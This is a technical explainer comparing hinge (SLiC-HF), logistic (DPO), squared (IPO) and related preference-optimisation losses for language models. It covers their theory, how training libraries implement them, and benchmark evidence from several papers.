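Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer the first of two answers. With β = 1, training minimises p · f(ρ) + (1 − p) · f(−ρ), and the minimising ρ is the gap that each loss produces for that split of votes. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives the formulas for the logistic and squared losses. The hinge value, derived here by the same method, is ρ = 1 for p strictly between one half and 1, because the expected loss falls until that point and rises afterwards.

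| Share preferring the first answer | Logistic (DPO): log(p/(1 − p)) | Normalised hinge: 1 | Squared (IPO): 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 |

When one response is preferred 100% of the time, any gap of 1 or more minimises the hinge loss, but training that starts from a gap of zero has no incentive to widen it past 1, because the loss doesn't fall any further.

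The hinge keeps the gap from growing without limit, as it can under DPO, but it doesn't account for the size of the majority that prefers an answer. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the hinge-trained model gives the first one 73%, whether 55% of raters prefer it or all of them do. DPO matches the raters' shares exactly in these two cases (55% and 100%), while IPO gives 52% and 73%. A narrow majority may reflect little more than noise in the ratings, yet the hinge produces the same result for it as for a unanimous preference.

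The difference is smaller in datasets with one judgement per pair, since every observed share is then 100% and both the hinge and the squared loss push the gap towards 1. The strength of a preference then affects training only when similar pairs have opposite labels. The runaway is easier to produce. When Tang and colleagues repeated the three-answer experiment with β = 1, models trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all converged on always giving the top answer. The other three losses kept that answer's probability closer to the reference model's.

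### Experiments with the six losses

Tang and colleagues tested the losses on the Reddit summarisation task. In a synthetic experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters. It relabelled the training pairs and judged the trained models' summaries against those of a fixed, strong model. Because this judge defined which answers were better, the trained models could not score well by exploiting differences between the judge and real people. The group trained models with a range of β values for 20,000 steps each and evaluated them every 2,000 steps.

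As the models moved away from their starting point, the win rate first rose and then fell. All six losses showed a similar pattern, with similar peaks at about the same KL divergence. The best β, however, was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. The paper also gives 1 as the best value for the logistic loss over the whole of training, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide.

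The theory predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. Near zero, the exponential loss should need the same β as the squared loss, and the logistic loss should need twice as much. The shapes of the losses farther from zero probably account for much of the remaining difference. The hinge loss fits the theory less well. Tang and colleagues expected it to regularize the model about as strongly as the squared loss does, but at high β its KL divergence lay between those of the squared and logistic losses.

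They then trained models on the real human preferences and had PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries with those of the SFT model. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak win rates were similar. Models trained at β = 0.1 were also roughly equal when compared directly. Liu and colleagues likewise found that DPO's loss had only a small lead over the normalised hinge on summaries. Choosing β mattered more than choosing the loss, and a β that worked well in one experiment did not necessarily work well in the other.

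### The original SLiC-HF loss

In GPO, "SLiC" means the normalised hinge loss. Tang and colleagues mention that the original method also has a supervised component, which they leave out, and they list the framework's inability to handle such terms as a limitation.

The original hinge still fits the family if we assume a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, because ρ then equals the raw gap. Under the theorem, the matching RLHF objective would penalise departures from this uniform distribution, which is unrelated to the SFT model. Only the fine-tuning term would then tie the loss to good text. The Taylor expansion doesn't help either, because raw gaps generally do not start at zero.

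Leaving out the reference model may have an advantage. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) study a wider family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and GPO. Under mild assumptions about the data, they prove that if the reference model is optimal for some prompts and poor for others, any loss in the family that improves the model on the poor prompts must make it worse on the optimal ones. This happens because every pair starts at ρ = 0, where the loss can still fall, however good the reference model is. The original hinge, by contrast, is already zero for any pair that the SFT model ranks correctly by the full margin, although training on other pairs can still change the model's good behaviour.

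Agarwal and colleagues at Google Research keep SLiC-HF in its original form. They describe each method by its loss, the model it uses to normalise probabilities, and any added constraint. They treat SLiC-HF's fine-tuning term as one such constraint. It narrows the set of models that training can reach, which helps when the dataset has no information about many possible answers.

Their main theorem bounds the KL divergence between an ideal model and the trained one. The bound gets worse if the dataset covers the ideal model's answers poorly, if gaps can become very large, or if the loss has little curvature. Where the loss is nearly flat, a model can be far from the ideal gap and still have an almost optimal loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so the theory favours IPO over DPO. However, the squared loss corresponds to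 a model of preferences in which probabilities rise linearly with score differences, which they consider less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, training with each loss both with and without a reference model. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the results with the SFT model's summaries. Both versions of the logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared loss improved about as fast at first and then held steady. By the end, the average gap was about 73 for DPO, which uses the logistic loss, and 5 for IPO, which uses the squared loss. Some of that difference comes from β, which was 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss, although 0.1 was the best of the three values they tried for the logistic loss.

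Using a reference model gave a small but consistent improvement with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the comparison was unclear because the version without a reference model was slightly better early on, and the version with one did better only after both had collapsed.

These results are compatible with GPO's finding that the losses reach similar peak performance, since the losses differed mainly after the peak. Agarwal and colleagues used a learning rate three to ten times as high as in GPO's synthetic experiment, which may have made the collapse more severe. The squared loss's advantage would be smaller for a developer who stops training at the best checkpoint.

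None of this shows how SLiC-HF's hinge loss compares. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a squared hinge, which has curvature only up to z = 1, but they derive no specific bound for the plain hinge and do not test it.

### Preferences that no score can represent

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that SLiC (here the normalised hinge) and IPO have an advantage over DPO because they do not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. This is partly right for IPO, because its optimum depends on how often each answer beats the others on average, which is well defined for any set of preferences. But DPO does not strictly require Bradley-Terry either. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO matches RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward even when preferences do not follow that model, provided that a best fit exists.

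Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO gives each answer a single score and compares answers by subtracting scores. For any three answers A, B and C, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A must therefore add up to zero. The log-odds of real preferences need not add up to zero in this way, and Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when they do, apart from cases with zero probability. This restriction holds whatever the loss, so it also applies to IPO and both forms of SLiC.

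Cyclic preferences are the clearest case in which the gaps cannot all reach their targets, because gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. Fitting each pair exactly would require three gaps of 1.39 (the log-odds) under DPO's loss, 0.6 under the squared loss or 1 under the hinge loss. If the data contain each pair equally often, none of the three losses can do better than leaving all the gaps at zero, so the model learns nothing. DPO's loss then stays at its starting value of 0.69 per pair, while a classifier that could treat each pair separately would reach 0.50. A larger language model would not help. Wills and colleagues show that, as long as probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, this kind of mismatch sets a lower bound on the excess loss that no increase in network size removes.

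The problem can arise even when the preferences give a consistent ranking. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 94% prefer A to C. If the actual share is different, DPO cannot match all three shares. The hinge loss has a target gap of 1 for every pair, which cannot be met even at 94%, because gaps of 1 from A to B and from B to C add up to a gap of 2 from A to C. With equal numbers of each pair, minimizing the hinge loss produces this larger gap but still ranks the answers correctly.

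SLiC-HF's pairwise ranking model can represent cyclic preferences because it takes both summaries as input together. Training a language model on the ranking model's labels cannot preserve these cycles, because the language model assigns each summary a single log-probability.

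## How practitioners choose among the methods

SLiC-HF came out first, but DPO became more widely used. Nathan Lambert, in his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributed this to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". He listed Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B as models trained with DPO or a variant, and named none trained with SLiC-HF. Zephyr-β did not appear until October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, because users first had to work out which data and settings suited the method, in particular very low learning rates. SLiC-HF may never have received that kind of attention.

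In the September 2026 edition, Lambert reports that developers of leading models still use direct methods such as DPO extensively, mainly because these methods are simple. The developers use them for preference training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. His recent examples include Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. He doesn't describe any of these models as using a hinge loss. He also notes that reinforcement learning has slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, and he expects investment in reasoning models to move preference training back towards reinforcement learning.

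### What "SLiC" means in software

Several training libraries offer a hinge loss as an option in their DPO trainer. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the setting is `loss_type="hinge"`. It selects the normalised hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), which the *DPO Trainer* documentation describes as a hinge on the normalised likelihood, with β as the reciprocal of the margin. If the user supplies no reference model, TRL uses the model as it was before training. The user has to add and weight the fine-tuning term as a separate loss.

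A second library, Twinkle, has a similar option. According to its *DPO Loss* page, the default settings use a reference model and give the fine-tuning term a weight of zero. A user who selects the hinge loss in either library and keeps the defaults is therefore not running the 2023 SLiC-HF method.

| | SLiC-HF (2023) | TRL hinge option | Twinkle hinge option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Raw | Reference-adjusted | Reference-adjusted by default |
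| Margin | δ, set to 1.0 | 1/β | Set through β, 0.1 by default |
| Fine-tuning term | Included | Separate option | Weight 0 by default |
| Pairs | Human pairs or ranked samples from the SFT model | User's dataset | User's dataset |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless presents the TRL option as SLiC-HF. Its example sets β to 0.1, which gives a margin of 10. The guide's formula contains a δ that the code never sets, but this is harmless because only the ratio of β to δ determines where a pair stops contributing.

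Twinkle can come close to the original SLiC-HF loss. Its `reference_free` setting removes the reference model, β = 1/δ should give the right margin, and a positive fine-tuning weight restores the missing fine-tuning term. That term would still act on the preferred answer in each pair, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the example answer or the best-ranked candidate. Cerebras offers the same setting in its DPO code and describes it as assuming a reference model that gives all responses equal probability.

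The names of the losses also vary. An older release of a fine-tuning library from PyTorch calls the normalised hinge "RSOLoss", after Liu and colleagues' rejection sampling method, although the function computes only the loss and does no sampling.

### Sampling fresh pairs during training

In 2024, three groups tested DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge on pairs the model generated during training. Their models were small by the standards of the time, but their tests are still the most direct comparisons of the three losses in this setting.

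In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. Yao Zhao, the first author of SLiC-HF, co-wrote the paper. At each step, the model wrote two answers to a prompt, the larger PaLM 2-L chose the better one, and the model trained on that pair. Human raters then compared its Reddit summaries with those of a model trained with the same loss on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs.

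| Loss | Fresh pairs better | Tie | Fixed pairs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Normalised hinge | 71% | 27% | 2% |

Fresh pairs helped with every loss, but part of the gain may come from the labels, because PaLM 2-L labeled the fresh pairs and humans labeled the fixed ones. The table doesn't show which loss is best, because raters never compared the losses with each other.

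Guo and colleagues' comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of the hinge's cut-off. After preliminary experiments, they set β to 0.002 for the hinge, so its loss reaches zero only at a gap of 500. Few if any pairs are likely to have reached that gap, so the loss was in effect linear and kept widening every gap. At their setting for IPO, the target gap was 0.5.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, better isolated the effect of fresh pairs. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and labelled all the pairs with one reward model, including the fixed pairs, which came from the SFT model. They also tested replacing the usual fixed reference model with whichever model generated the current pairs. The table shows the average win rate against human-written answers on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, over three runs.

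| Loss | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs, fixed reference model | Fresh pairs, updated reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| IPO | 80.1% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Normalised hinge | 82.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The hinge loss's lead with fixed pairs is doubtful. It comes mostly from the harmlessness task, where the paper reports the same mean and standard deviation for the hinge loss and IPO, which may be a copying error. On the other two tasks, the hinge loss led DPO by 2.0 and 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of DPO's runs. The same reward model also scored the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its errors.

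The last column shows a near-tie because the reference model in those runs was updated before every step, so ρ was zero whenever the gradient was computed. Only the slope of each loss at zero then matters. The three losses give gradients that point in the same direction but differ in size, so choosing between them amounts to choosing a learning rate.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the IPO, DPO and hinge losses. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise news articles, tried five regularisation strengths for each loss, and repeated the best configuration with three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, summaries from IPO won 61% of comparisons with DPO and 61% with the hinge loss. DPO and the hinge loss were level, at 49% to 51%.

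The paper's labels carried more information than usual because a preference model gave the probability that each answer was better, instead of picking a single winner. The loss weighted both possible orders by these probabilities. IPO and DPO adjust their target gaps to the probabilities, but the hinge loss does not. DPO still did no better than the hinge loss, so the labels alone do not explain IPO's lead. Six of IPO's seven inventors co-wrote the paper, and no other group has reported a comparable lead in the experiments described here.

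Some researchers doubt that any of these losses suits online training without changes. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that the losses were designed for fixed data and that Guo and colleagues did not adapt them enough. The gains from updating the reference model support that criticism.

### Benchmarks on newer models

By 2025, researchers were comparing the losses on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from instruction-tuned models and trained them on answers that reward models had ranked. The table shows the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. The two Llama columns differ in the reward model that ranked the answers.

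| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, newer reward model | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 48.7 |
| Original SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 24.1 | 33.9 | 65.1 |
| CPO | 29.6 | 26.2 | 36.5 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 20.3 | 48.2 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 30.2 | 55.6 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 30.4 | 57.7 | 73.6 |

CPO (2024) is close to SLiC-HF with a logistic loss. It uses the raw gap and a fine-tuning term and has no reference model, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of the loss's shape. On Llama 3, CPO beat SLiC-HF by less than 3 points, while DPO beat CPO by more than 10, so most of SLiC-HF's deficit to DPO on that model comes from something other than the shape of its loss. Liu and colleagues had also found that the reference model mattered more than the shape. Results on the other models are less clear.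 SLiC-HF beat CPO by almost 9 points on Gemma, and both methods beat DPO on Mistral.

A reference model is not essential for good results, however. SimPO (2024) and RePO have none and did best in all four columns. Both use the average log-probability per token instead of the total, so a long answer is not at a disadvantage merely because it has more tokens. SimPO applies a logistic loss to the difference between the two averages, with a target margin. RePO replaces that with a hinge:

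max(0, γ − (average log-probability of y⁺ − average log-probability of y⁻)).

RePO is SLiC-HF with length normalisation and without the fine-tuning term. It is also the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity, once the optimizer has rescaled the gradients. Its cut-off was active, unlike that of Guo and colleagues' hinge. With the margin γ set to 0.4, the share of pairs past the margin rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run. Performance rose and then fell as γ increased, so the margin still needs tuning.

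Wu and colleagues also used the hinge in DPO, keeping its reference model, which appears to give the normalised hinge loss. The adjusted win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 with the newer reward model, and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, a second automatic test, the gains were 3.0 and 5.4 points, respectively. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had found a small advantage for DPO's loss, so which loss shape works better seems to depend on the model, the data and the tuning.

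The comparison with the original SLiC-HF is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues state that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but their list of search ranges omits SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF's one win over DPO, on Mistral 7B Instruct, is also uncertain. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, report 26.8% for DPO on that model, compared with 20.3% in the RePO paper, which puts DPO ahead of SLiC. Their SLiC results for the two instruction-tuned models are identical to RePO's, so they don't count as a replication. They do add evidence on models without prior instruction tuning, where DPO beat SLiC by 18.2% to 12.3% on Llama 3 and by 15.1% to 10.9% on Mistral.

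AMaPO keeps the logistic loss and gives each pair its own margin. The margin is zero for pairs that the model already ranks better than the batch average, and grows for the others. Like a hinge loss, this concentrates training on difficult pairs, but the easy pairs keep some gradient. The evidence for setting the margin to zero on easy pairs is mixed. Removing this feature lowered the adjusted win rate from 26.3% to 22.3% on the Llama 3 base model but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% on the instruction-tuned one.

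*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a loss with its minimum at βρ = 1, where the normalised hinge reaches zero. Its slope with respect to z = βρ is (z − 1)exp(−z), so it reduces a gap that is too wide, though more gently than IPO does. The paper's motivation is the growth in DPO's gradient that Yan and colleagues described, which occurs when the gradient is taken with respect to probabilities but not log-probabilities.

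Claims that a new loss beats DPO have generally held up poorly. *ConfPO* (2025) notes that SimPO improved on DPO in standard benchmarks, while many other variants, including SLiC-HF, showed no consistent advantage. Lambert considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. He cites, among other work, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which studies losses including DPO, IPO and SimPO.

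### Practical considerations

Memory used to be a stronger argument for SLiC-HF. A simple DPO implementation keeps the reference model loaded throughout training, which Lambert says doubles memory use. But the reference model's log-probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so developers can compute them once, store them and unload the model. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by 50%. TRL has a setting for it, though it doesn't work with streamed datasets. Developers also can't precompute everything before training if the model keeps generating new pairs, so a loss without a reference model still saves memory in that case.

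A ranking model takes extra resources, but developers who have one can use it to label answers from the model they are training, as in SLiC-HF-sample-rank. Repeating this process may help. In the 2024 experiments, when Xu and colleagues split the same labelling budget into two rounds and updated the reference model between them, DPO's win rate rose from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. A general-purpose language model can also do the labelling; Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L.

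Developers without a ranking model can build preference pairs from the answers of two models of different quality. For both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The idea is that the contrast between the answers matters more than which models wrote them. Tülu 3's developers concluded in 2024 that some answers should come from the model being trained, so practice is still changing.

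IPO and the hinge loss are better suited to noisy labels because they target a finite gap between preferred and rejected responses. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with a fixed set of human preference pairs, DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. TRL also offers a robust version of DPO's loss in which users specify how often they expect labels to be flipped.

All of the losses need tuning. Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO's performance fell much faster than DPO's when regularisation was too strong. Settings also do not transfer between losses. Guo and colleagues preferred a β 50 times as large for DPO as for the hinge loss.

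Changing the loss may not control answer length, so practitioners need to address length separately. SLiC-HF-direct produced ever longer summaries despite its fine-tuning term, and Wu and colleagues found that CPO, which has a similar term, wrote answers about 50% longer than other methods. One remedy is to average log-probabilities per token, which TRL offers for the logistic loss. Another is to change the labels. Guo and colleagues instructed the labelling model to prefer shorter answers, which cut the average length from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than the SFT model's.

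DPO remains a sensible first choice for a fixed set of preference pairs. TRL and Twinkle use it by default, users have years of experience with its settings, and it beat the original SLiC-HF in most of the benchmarks above.

A hinge or squared loss makes more sense for long runs on fixed data, where Agarwal and colleagues found the squared loss much more stable. IPO is also worth trying when a preference model supplies probabilities. The normalised hinge is easy to test in TRL, requiring only one changed setting and a new search for β. RePO is a reasonable candidate for developers who want to avoid a reference model.
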